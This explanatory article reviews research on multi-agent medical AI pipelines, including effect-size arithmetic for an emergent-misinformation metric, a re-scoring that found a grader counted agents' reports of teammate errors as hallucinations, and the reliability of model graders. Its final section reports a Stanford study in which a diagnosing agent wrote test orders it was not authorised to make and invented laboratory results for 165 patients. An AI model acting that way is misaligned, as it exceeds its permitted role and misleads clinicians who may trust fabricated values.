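If each case has a score between 0 and 1, Sharma's percentages must be relative increases, because increases in percentage points would give larger effect sizes than he reports. The standard deviation of such scores cannot exceed 0.5, so a rise of 32.4 percentage points would give a d of at least 0.324 / 0.5, or about 0.65, but Sharma reports 0.58. On eICU, a rise of 41.6 points would give at least 0.83, but he reports 0.68.

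This reasoning assumes that he divided by the variation between cases rather than the variation in how much each case changed. The p-value for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the instructions had no effect) supports this assumption. With two separate groups of 200 cases, a d of 0.34 gives a p-value of about 0.0007, close to the reported 0.0006. If he had used the variation in each case's change, the p-value would have been a few in a million.

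The percentages are relative, so their practical importance depends on the starting rate, which the abstract doesn't give. A relative rise of 32.4% would take a rate of 10% to 13.2%, but a rate of 50% to 66.2%. The fall of 48% and the rise of 32.4% may also have started from different rates, since one was measured on vignettes and the other on real records.

The effect sizes also suggest that the EMR in this study was a graded score, such as the share of a plan's recommendations that are new, rather than the share of cases with any new recommendations. If it were the share of cases, a relative rise of 8.6% could give a d of at most about 0.41, reached if the rate rose from 92% to 100%, but GPT-OSS-120b's d was 0.49. If Sharma did use a graded score, the rates in the second study are not comparable with the 30% to 56% of cases in the first.

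For GPT-4o-mini on MIMIC-IV, a d of 0.58 means about 72% of the cases with the instructions scored higher than the average case without them, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The effect is moderate, and the two groups overlap a lot. GPT-OSS-120b had a smaller percentage change than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a larger d, because its scores varied less from case to case relative to their average.

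### Six comparisons

The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05 and six independent comparisons with no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 6, or about 0.0083, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back below 5%.

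Four of the six results pass the stricter threshold, including both for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick's increase on eICU, with a p-value of 0.044, would be significant as a single test but is not after the correction. The six comparisons in the abstract all appear to concern the WHO-derived set. If Sharma also made the same comparisons for the other three sets, the total would be 24 and the threshold would be about 0.002, which the same four results would still pass.

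Luck may explain part of the decrease on vignettes, but it is a poor explanation for the increases on real records. If a researcher picks the best result from the 16 combinations of four sets and four models, it will usually look better than it really is. The benefit should then shrink on new cases, but this effect wouldn't turn it into a significant increase in two separate databases.

Background novelty is also less of a problem for the second study than for the first. Random variation adds new recommendations whether or not the prompts contain safety instructions, so much of it should cancel out when Sharma compares outputs with and without them. His evidence that the instructions changed GPT-4o-mini's output in opposite directions on vignettes and on real records is therefore fairly strong. Whether the change on real records made the plans less accurate is a separate question.

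### Longer answers

Safety instructions could raise the EMR without causing any errors. An instruction to be transparent and protect the patient may lead a model to add explanations, warnings and suggestions that a doctor review the plan. These additions make the output longer, and a longer output contains more claims that have no match in the solo runs. If Sharma gave the instructions only to the pipeline and not to the solo agents, even a standard warning prompted by them would count as new.

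Sharma tested whether wordiness explained the effect by repeating the measurement with a language model extracting the claims. He reports that the result did not support that explanation (d = 1.20, p < 0.001). This effect is about twice the size of those in the main comparisons, so the new material was not merely padding that the original method had mistaken for claims.

How far this answers the objection depends on what he compared. If he counted new claims, a longer plan would naturally contain more of them. The share of claims that are new would be a fairer measure, but it can also rise with length. Suppose the first ten recommendations in a plan are standard and eight of them appear in the solo runs, while the next ten are less essential and only four appear there. The share of new recommendations is then 20% in a ten-item plan and 40% in a 20-item plan. To remove the effect of length,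 Sharma could ask for the same number of recommendations with and without the safety instructions, or compare only plans of similar length.

The vignette results count against the simplest version of the objection. The same WHO-derived instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate on the vignettes, so they can't have added new material in every setting. They may have had a different effect on intensive-care summaries because these patients have more problems and treatments for a cautious model to comment on.

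The rate may have risen on the real summaries for reasons other than the patients being real. These summaries came from intensive care and probably differed from the invented vignettes in length, tidiness and number of diagnoses. To find out which difference mattered, Sharma could write synthetic intensive-care summaries in the style of the real ones, or cut the real ones to the length of a vignette. If the rate still rose on realistic synthetic summaries, the cause would be the type of case, and developers could improve their vignettes instead of abandoning them.

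Experiments on single models confirm that the type of text can affect whether a model accepts false information. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, in The Straits Times, describes research in which 20 models accepted fabricated information from about 32% of sources overall. The figure was almost 47% when the information appeared in a real hospital discharge summary, and 9% when it came from a Reddit post. The researchers had planted the false statements, so they knew what a model should reject. Sharma's intensive-care summaries had no answer key, which makes it much harder to establish that a new recommendation is wrong.

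Sharma collected 1,550 severity assessments after the main trials. These could show whether the instructions led to more dangerous advice or only to more advice, but the abstract gives no figures from them.

### Who has checked the results

Sharma is the sole author of the second study, and neither its abstract nor The Pioneer's report on the first mentions a clinician reviewing the agents' recommendations. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either study. A useful first step would be for two or three doctors to read a few hundred of the new recommendations alongside the patients' records, without knowing which came from a pipeline. They could judge separately whether each one was new, wrong or dangerous, since the headline figures don't distinguish these.

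Sharma discloses that he wrote GAIF-4, one of the four instruction sets. His stake in the EMR is probably more important, since it is one of the four metrics in the GAIF-4 specification. The specification describes each metric as "independently validated through separate research", but the research it cites for the EMR is his own first study. Sharma also lists that study among the sources for GAIF, a broader framework for managing AI in large organisations, which includes a model of how safety declines when systems are combined. A high rate of emergent misinformation makes both frameworks look more necessary.

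However, Sharma reports in the second study that none of his instruction sets produced a significant reduction on real records, and he advises hospitals to test any such instructions on their own data and with their own model. He has also released an open-source toolkit for calculating the GAIF-4 measures, so other researchers can examine his method. Its 59 software tests can confirm that the code runs as intended, but not that a higher score means more harm to patients.

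The choice of models is another limitation. GPT-4o-mini, which produced the clearest reversal, was small and inexpensive even at release, and the increases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120b were much smaller in relative terms. A stronger model might follow the WHO-derived instructions without adding doubtful advice, or it might write longer plans and score worse on the EMR.

The closest test on a more recent model is *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), which examined ten outputs from a pipeline built on Gemini-3.5-Flash. They contained 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and omitted 12 that were relevant to the case. The 15 made up 20% of all errors, so there were about 75 errors, or seven or eight per output. The study is not a replication, because its counts do not separate out the errors that a single agent would also have made. The EMR counts only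 what a pipeline adds, so the 12 omissions would not have raised it, and a pipeline that left out a patient's chemotherapy could still have a perfect score.

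## A re-scored experiment: when the grader mistakes a reported error for a false claim

Sharma used language models to grade his agents' advice, as many researchers do, because doctors are slow and expensive. A model grader can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues found this problem in an earlier preprint by the same author, *Hallucination as Context Drift* (June 2026), which had concluded that agents hallucinate more when they see all of each other's messages. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion. When Rodrigues re-scored a later version of the experiment, nearly all of the increase came from the grader counting agents' reports of a teammate's mistake as hallucinations.

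### The original experiment

Three agents plan a trip for two people. A planner writes the itinerary, a booking agent handles flights and hotels, and an advisor covers weather and restaurants. Six facts are fixed: the destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and length of the trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong city and airport, with instructions to repeat them in every update. The advisor got the weather for the wrong month, and the planner got notes that list only part of the trip. In a second task, three agents plan a software project, and the developer agent has the wrong platform and technology.

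Each trial has six steps, and every agent writes a short text at each step. Under No-Sync, the agents exchange no messages. Under Full-Broadcast, each agent's text goes to the other two, and each pair of agents also compares summaries and looks for contradictions. The task prompt tells the agents to flag any discrepancy they find.

In the travel task, the preprint reported a hallucination rate of 0.492 under No-Sync and 0.658 under Full-Broadcast, a relative increase of 34%. Rodrigues called this contamination, meaning that one agent's false belief had spread to its teammates. The software task showed no increase. The preprint's runs saved only the grader's summaries, so nobody can grade their outputs again. In a rebuilt version that Rodrigues did not publish, the rate rose even more, from 0.289 to 0.554 with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Rodrigues re-scored the outputs from this version, which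 still exist.

The grader in the rebuilt version was GPT-4o-mini. It checked each of a trial's eight outputs against six facts and flagged every fact that the output contradicted. The hallucination rate is the share of these 48 checks that produced a flag, so the increase of 0.265 meant about 13 more flags per trial.

### Asserting and mentioning

Suppose the trip is to Barcelona, but the booking agent has been told Lisbon. A planner that writes "your flight to Lisbon leaves on Monday" falsely states the destination. Rodrigues contrasts this with a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", which mentions the wrong destination to correct it. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it could count both sentences as hallucinations.

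Such grading mistakes would not cancel out when Rodrigues compared the two conditions, because they would be more common under Full-Broadcast. There the planner repeatedly sees the wrong city and has instructions to flag it, whereas under No-Sync it never sees the booking agent's text and so has nothing to correct. The measured rate would therefore be higher under Full-Broadcast even if no agent believed a teammate's error.

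Rodrigues writes the rate that counts every mention as the sum of two others, which gives

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributed errors.

An attributed error is a wrong value that the output presents only as someone else's claim or as one side of an unresolved conflict. A planner that asks whether the trip is to Lisbon or Barcelona hasn't asserted anything false, although it may have failed to finish the plan. Rodrigues suggests recording that separately, as a failure to complete the task.

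### The results after re-scoring

Three graders, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan before running them and used the majority label. A later check used Claude Opus 5.5 to extract claims from a subset of the outputs. The table gives the rate under Full-Broadcast minus the rate under No-Sync, with 95% intervals.

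| Agents and task | Grader | Counting mentions | Counting only assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, travel | majority of three | +0.200 (0.152 to 0.247) | −0.021 (−0.046 to +0.004) |
| Llama 3.3, travel | majority of three | +0.192 (0.138 to 0.247) | +0.002 (−0.045 to +0.049) |
| Haiku 4.5, software | majority of three | −0.002 (−0.094 to +0.091) | −0.050 (−0.103 to +0.003) |
| Haiku 4.5, travel | Opus 5.5 | +0.144 (0.119 to 0.169) | −0.016 (−0.048 to +0.016) |
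| Llama 3.3, travel | Opus 5.5 | +0.138 (0.078 to 0.198) | +0.044 (0.003 to 0.084) |
| Haiku 4.5, software | Opus 5.5 | – | −0.041 (−0.094 to +0.012) |

When Haiku agents planned a trip, Full-Broadcast added nearly ten mentions of wrong values per trial. False assertions fell by about one per trial, which could be due to chance. The three graders labelled 50 planner and advisor outputs written under Full-Broadcast. In 49, the wrong destination appeared only as another source's claim, and in the remaining one, the destination was correct.

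The evidence for Llama agents is less clear. The three graders' scores show almost no change in assertions, while Opus 5.5's show an increase of about two per trial, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Two of the 40 Llama outputs from teammates of the booking agent asserted the wrong destination. Some errors may therefore have spread, but even by Opus 5.5's count the effect was about a third of what the mention rate suggested.

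Rodrigues also checked that the stricter score could detect false assertions. Giving Haiku agents the false information raised the score by 0.120 (0.112 to 0.129) compared with agents that had received none. This check mainly involves errors the agents were told to state, so it does not show that the graders would notice a planner adopting the booking agent's city without saying so. Before the re-scoring, two graders that had to choose between "adopts" and "reports" put six and seven of the same 50 outputs under "adopts", so the boundary between the two depends partly on the labels available.

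### New runs with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5

Rodrigues then ran 40 new travel trials per condition with Haiku 4.5 agents, graded by Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Full-Broadcast lowered the rate of false assertions by 0.051 (0.038 to 0.063) if both graders had to agree that an assertion was false, but raised it by 0.016 (0.002 to 0.030) if one grader was enough. Under the plan, the less favourable result would count when the two differed, so Rodrigues does not claim that sharing messages had no effect. Counting mentions gave an increase under either rule.

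When both graders had to agree, the increase in mentions was larger without the instructions to report conflicts (0.116) than with them (0.056). Agents apparently comment on a teammate's contradictory claim without being asked.

In the first full-sized comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, 304 of the 720 replies under Full-Broadcast reached the length limit and stopped mid-answer, compared with one of 720 under No-Sync. An unfinished reply is less likely to contain a false assertion, so Rodrigues only described the fall in assertions, from 0.150 to 0.017, and did not test it.

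A smaller rerun with a higher limit had no truncated replies. With Opus 5.5 also grading, sharing messages lowered the rate of false assertions, the stricter count, from 0.156 to 0.018 over 16 trials per condition, a difference of 0.138 (0.121 to 0.155). This was probably because the booking agent could now see its teammates' correct destination. The mention rate rose by 0.228 (0.196 to 0.260), so an experimenter who counted mentions would have concluded that sharing messages made these agents much less accurate.

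The sign changes in the Haiku results are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one figure. Human labels for 120 of the re-scored outputs were still pending, so every result above comes from one set of models judging another. In the new runs, all the graders were Claude models reading text by Claude agents. The experiments also come from one author and 13 invented scenarios, so they cannot show how common this grading mistake is elsewhere.

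### Extraction, matching, truth and severity

The same mistake could inflate a count of emergent errors. Suppose the merging agent for the woman with atrial fibrillation writes, "The knee report recommends naproxen, but she should not take it with apixaban." This is good advice, but a grader looking for plans that mention both drugs might record a dangerous interaction. An agent working alone has no recommendation from another agent to reject, so this false alarm would seldom occur in a solo run. The experimenter would find the supposed error only in the pipeline and count it as emergent.

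To count emergent errors correctly, a grader has to extract the claims in the output, match them against the solo runs, decide which are false, and judge how much harm they could do. Mistakes at these steps compound, as they do across the stages of a pipeline. If each step were independently 90% accurate, the grader would handle only about 66% of real errors correctly. A mistake at any step can also make it count errors that do not exist.

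Extraction can be very accurate when the task is simple. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to list the diagnoses and next steps in a model's answer, among other labelling tasks. A clinician who checked the graders found that at least 95% of the items they identified were correct, and that they identified at least 96% of the items they should have. But listing the diagnoses in an answer is easier than judging whether the writer endorses them, and the travel grader made its mistake on that kind of judgment.

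A grader can mistake a propagated error for an emergent one if it fails to match the false claim to the same claim in a solo run. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of points from scientific peer reviews. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. Suppose a set of care plans contains 100 false claims that also appear in the solo runs and ten that do not. A grader that missed matches at the same rate would wrongly count about 13 of the 100 as emergent, which is more than the ten that really are.

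Matching claims could also hide real emergent errors, because each claim has to be compared with many others. If each comparison has a 3.2% chance of a false match, a new claim has a 48% chance of being wrongly matched with at least one of 20 unrelated claims. The true figure is probably lower, since most claims in a care plan are obviously different from each other.

*ClinHallu* (2026) compared how a grader and two people with medical backgrounds judged the truth of models' reasoning about medical questions. It used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader's kappa with the humans was 0.87 for whether the answer was correct and 0.79 to 0.83 for three kinds of hallucination, slightly below the humans' agreement with each other.

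Subtle falsehoods may be much harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. Emergent errors are often built from correct parts, so they may resemble the altered concepts.

Severity is less clear-cut. The same review reports a kappa of 0.67 for sorting clinical errors into four levels of risk. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), graders and clinicians scored within one point of each other 79% of the time on clinical safety, the lowest rate among the six dimensions. Clinicians' agreement with each other also varied, from 63% to 93% across the dimensions, so a grader that disagrees with one doctor is not always wrong.

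### How well graders agree with clinicians

Model graders agree with human experts fairly well on average. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used model graders. Median agreement with experts was 83% in the 13 studies that reported simple agreement, and median kappa was 0.78 in the ten that reported it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of model graders matched the original experts' scores more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel re-scored only 30 cases.

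An average agreement score can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a panel of graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The panel's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and it recommends validating graders separately on each criterion.

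Graders are particularly weak on rare categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had a panel of graders and two clinicians classify 95 simulated emergency consultations. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the model gave in to the patient's request. But the clinicians classified 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoiding the issue, and the panel never used that category. A grader could therefore have excellent overall agreement and still miss every case of an uncommon error.

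A grader's measured agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. One grader in the review by Li, Li and colleagues agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether models recognised that information was missing. Of 50 responses, four graders each approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other. The graders also tended to favour models from their own company.

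Using several graders helps less than it might seem, because they make some of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one specialised grader made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Rodrigues's majority votes have the same limitation, since three graders can agree on the same misreading.

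### How a small false-positive rate inflates a rare error

Suppose a pipeline puts a dangerous pair of drugs into 1% of its care plans. A grader detects 90% of these plans and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 plans, ten are dangerous and the grader flags nine. It also flags about 50 of the 990 safe plans. The reported rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85%,

nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged plans are safe. The false alarms dominate because there are so many more safe plans. With these error rates, the grader overstates the problem whenever fewer than a third of the plans are dangerous, and understates it above that.

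A grader that misses most errors can instead make the count too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that found only about a fifth of the defects in a system of transaction agents. If such a grader flagged 10% of outputs, the true rate might be 29% to 56%, although the paper offers this range as a rough illustration. If it flagged none, the true rate would still be almost entirely unknown.

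Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for these mistakes with a sample that humans have labelled. In terms of the example,

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate),

which gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. The difficulty is measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough. If doctors reviewed 100 safe plans and the grader had flagged five, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate would run from about 2% to 11%. The corrected rate of dangerous plans could then be anywhere from zero to about 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the number on the bottom of the fraction is then close to zero.

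Comparing the pipeline with solo runs removes much of this problem if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both. If no solo plan is dangerous, the grader flags 5% of them, and the pipeline's reported rate is 0.85 percentage points higher, close to the true difference of 1 point. But if the grader wrongly flags 10% of the pipeline's safe plans, because these sometimes mention a drug to reject it, and still flags 5% of solo plans, the pipeline's reported rate is 10.8% and the difference grows to 5.8 points. Measuring the grader's accuracy only on solo outputs would not reveal this, so the doctors would also have to label a sample from the pipeline.

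## The Stanford diagnosis study: the best components made a worse system

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (June 2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether the best models for each step of a diagnosis also make the best pipeline. They used real patient records, which include a diagnosis and so provide a firmer standard than a model's opinion of a care plan. A "best of breed" team, built from the top-scoring model for each of three steps, diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The most accurate team diagnosed 77.4% correctly, and one of the models in the best-of-breed team diagnosed 75.6% correctly when working alone.

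Bedi presented the study at a workshop in Toronto in August 2025. Accepted workshop papers do not enter the proceedings of KDD, a data-mining conference, according to its workshop page (KDD, 2025).

### The patients and the three steps

The records come from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 people who came to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) drew the dataset from MIMIC-IV, a database that Sharma also used. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis. A model starts with the history of the illness and has to request everything else.

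Hager and colleagues found that three models based on Llama 2 were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to request information than when they received it all at once. Doctors who received all the information for 80 of the patients did much better than the models. The German doctors averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor averaged 92.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with the Stanford results because the Stanford systems had to choose their own tests.

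In the Stanford teams, a gathering agent requests physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans for up to ten turns. An interpreting agent labels each laboratory value as high, normal or low. A diagnosing agent then ranks the possible diagnoses. Each agent receives the patient's history and the whole conversation so far.

The agents cannot look in the record themselves. When one requests a test in ordinary language, GPT-4o acts as a retriever. It compares the request with a list of the record's contents and returns the matching results, or replies that the test is unavailable. For scans, its instructions forbid it to suggest alternatives. The retriever is in effect another agent, and if it returned the wrong result, every later agent would work from that result. But GPT-4o was the retriever for the different systems, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the large differences between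 them.

### How the researchers chose the best components

Eight models first did the whole job alone, and the researchers scored each on all three steps.

| Model | Gathering (coverage per test) | Laboratory values read correctly | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.091 | 83.9% | **78.0%** |
| GPT-4o | **0.107** | 84.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.097 | 83.9% | 75.1% |
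| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.086 | 71.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.082 | **85.4%** | 74.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.082 | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.081 | 81.6% | 61.6% |

The best-of-breed team therefore used GPT-4o to gather, GPT-4.1 to interpret and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose.

The gathering score is coverage (the share of guideline-recommended tests that the agent requested) divided by the total number of tests it requested. This rewards agents for ordering few tests. The study lists eight blood tests for pancreatitis. If they count equally, an agent that orders only one of them scores 0.125 (1/8 divided by 1), and so does an agent that orders all eight (1 divided by 8). An agent that orders all eight plus two tests that are not on the list scores 0.1.

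The diagnosis score has a different problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78.0% using information it had gathered itself, so the score reflects both how well it chooses tests and how well it reasons from the results. It does not measure how well Gemini diagnoses from tests that another model chose.

### The results

The researchers then ran 26 teams and the eight single models on 1,190 patients held out for this comparison. The table groups the teams by their gathering agent and gives the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

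| Gathering | Interpreting | Diagnosing | All patients | Appendicitis | Pancreatitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4 | 93.6 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 77.3 | 93.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 93.6 | 57.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
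| o3-mini | o3-mini | o3-mini | 77.0 | 93.8 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 76.2 | 93.0 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 75.6 | 92.5 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3 | 91.5 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2 | 91.7 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
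| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 75.4 | 88.9 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 88.2 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8 | 87.1 | 61.0 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | 72.4 | 85.5 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.0 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 74.8 | 88.4 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
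| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 74.7 | 88.5 | 73.5 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.9 | 87.1 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | 71.9 | 85.0 | 62.2 | 65.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 86.7 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 86.4 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 62.9 |
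| **GPT-4o** | **GPT-4.1** | **Gemini 2.0 Flash (best of breed)** | **67.7** | **81.1** | **54.2** | **61.8** | **61.3** |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.4 | 80.1 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 71.8 | 85.9 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 53.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 69.2 | 81.8 | 70.6 | 53.9 | 61.3 |
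| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 | 64.3 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | – | – | 75.6 | 89.6 | 63.2 | 70.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | – | – | 74.4 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | – | – | 74.0 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.3 alone | – | – | 74.0 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | – | – | 74.0 | 85.7 | 72.5 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | – | – | 71.1 | 81.4 | 78.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
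| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | – | – | 70.6 | 85.2 | 65.0 | 57.1 | 62.1 |
| o3-mini alone | – | – | 63.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 43.6 |

The best-of-breed team beat only two of the other 25 teams and one of the eight single models. It trailed the most accurate team by 9.75 percentage points (95% interval 7.1 to 12.4), though this comparison is slightly unfair because it uses the best result out of many. The median team of the other 25 scored 73.2%, 5.5 points higher than the best-of-breed team. The 8-point gap to Gemini 2.0 Flash alone is probably a better guide, since Gemini had also made the most accurate diagnoses in the first round.

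The best-of-breed team did worse than the most accurate team on all four conditions, by 12 to 13 points on appendicitis and pancreatitis and by 4 to 7 points on the other two. Allowing more guesses raised its score but barely narrowed the gap. Its first five guesses included the correct diagnosis for 79.2% of patients, compared with 88.6% for the most accurate team, so how it ranked the diagnoses explains little of the difference.

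### Low costs and few tests

The abstract contrasts the team's low diagnostic accuracy with its "85.5% information accuracy", which is the share of laboratory values that the interpreting agent labelled correctly. This figure does not measure whether the team had the right information, and it is only modestly better than the most accurate team's 82.8%. Changing only the interpreting agent also had little effect on the diagnoses, never moving their accuracy by more than 1.7 points.

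The best-of-breed team and the most accurate team had similar computing costs, at 15.75 and 16.26, but the best-of-breed team had a much lower laboratory cost, at 14.36 compared with 49.56. It saved money by ordering fewer tests, an average of 1.7 per patient instead of 4.25, and it covered 46% of the recommended tests, compared with 71% for the most accurate team.

The best-of-breed team also requested a physical examination for only 54% of patients, compared with 78% for the most accurate team and about 94% for teams in which Claude gathered the information. Hager and colleagues note that the guidelines for all four conditions treat the examination as essential and preferably the first step. Bedi and colleagues describe the team as efficient at following guidelines, which is true only in that a large share of its few requests were for recommended tests.

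Working alone, o3-mini ordered almost no tests (an average of 0.03 per patient) and still diagnosed 63.5% of patients correctly, apparently from their histories. The best-of-breed team's accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher.

### Invented test results

To find out what had gone wrong, Bedi and colleagues compared the failures of the best-of-breed team with those of the most accurate team.

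| Failure among 1,190 patients | Best of breed | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test results | 165 (13.9%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Unauthorised test orders | 165 (13.9%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Too little information gathered | 84 (7.1%) | 23 (1.9%) |

The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o sometimes stopped gathering information too soon, and Gemini, the diagnosing agent, then tried to fill the gap. Gemini had no authority to order tests, but it wrote an order anyway and made up the result. In a hypothetical case, a gathering agent requests a blood count for a woman with upper abdominal pain and then stops. Nobody has measured her lipase, an enzyme that rises in pancreatitis, so the diagnosing agent writes an order for the test, invents a high value and diagnoses pancreatitis.

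An invented result is worse than an ordinary wrong diagnosis because a doctor reading the output may believe that a laboratory measured the value. It could also accompany a correct diagnosis, and then accuracy alone would not reveal it.

The most accurate team correctly diagnosed 174 patients whom the best-of-breed team did not. The researchers attribute 81 of these failures to invented results, 63 to insufficient information and 30 to other causes. Overall, the most accurate team diagnosed 116 more patients correctly, so the best-of-breed team must have been right about 58 patients whom the other team got wrong.

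The counts do not fully support the idea that missing information triggered the inventions. The researchers classified only 84 cases as having too little information, so at least 81 of the 165 inventions occurred outside that category. The researchers may have given each case only one label, or Gemini may have called for tests that they considered unnecessary.

### Poor fit or poor selection?

Bedi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to incompatible agents. They suggest that models from different companies phrase and format information differently, and that a diagnosing agent adapts poorly to an unfamiliar partner. As evidence, they report a median accuracy of 71.2% for teams of three different models, compared with 74.3% for teams built on one model and 74.8% for teams that used one model twice. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They left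 a DeepSeek team with unusually low accuracy out of the one-model group.

Which model gathered the information explains the results better. Apart from the DeepSeek team, every team that used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 for gathering scored below every team that used another model. Four of the six teams with three different models used GPT-4o for gathering, so the six teams' low median may have little to do with mixing models.

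Some teams differ in only one agent, which makes that agent's effect easier to isolate. With GPT-4.1 interpreting and Gemini diagnosing, accuracy was 67.7% when GPT-4o gathered information, 72.8% when Llama did and 73.2% when Claude did. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama or Claude raised accuracy by more than 5 points even though all three teams contain three different models, which suggests that variety is not the main problem.

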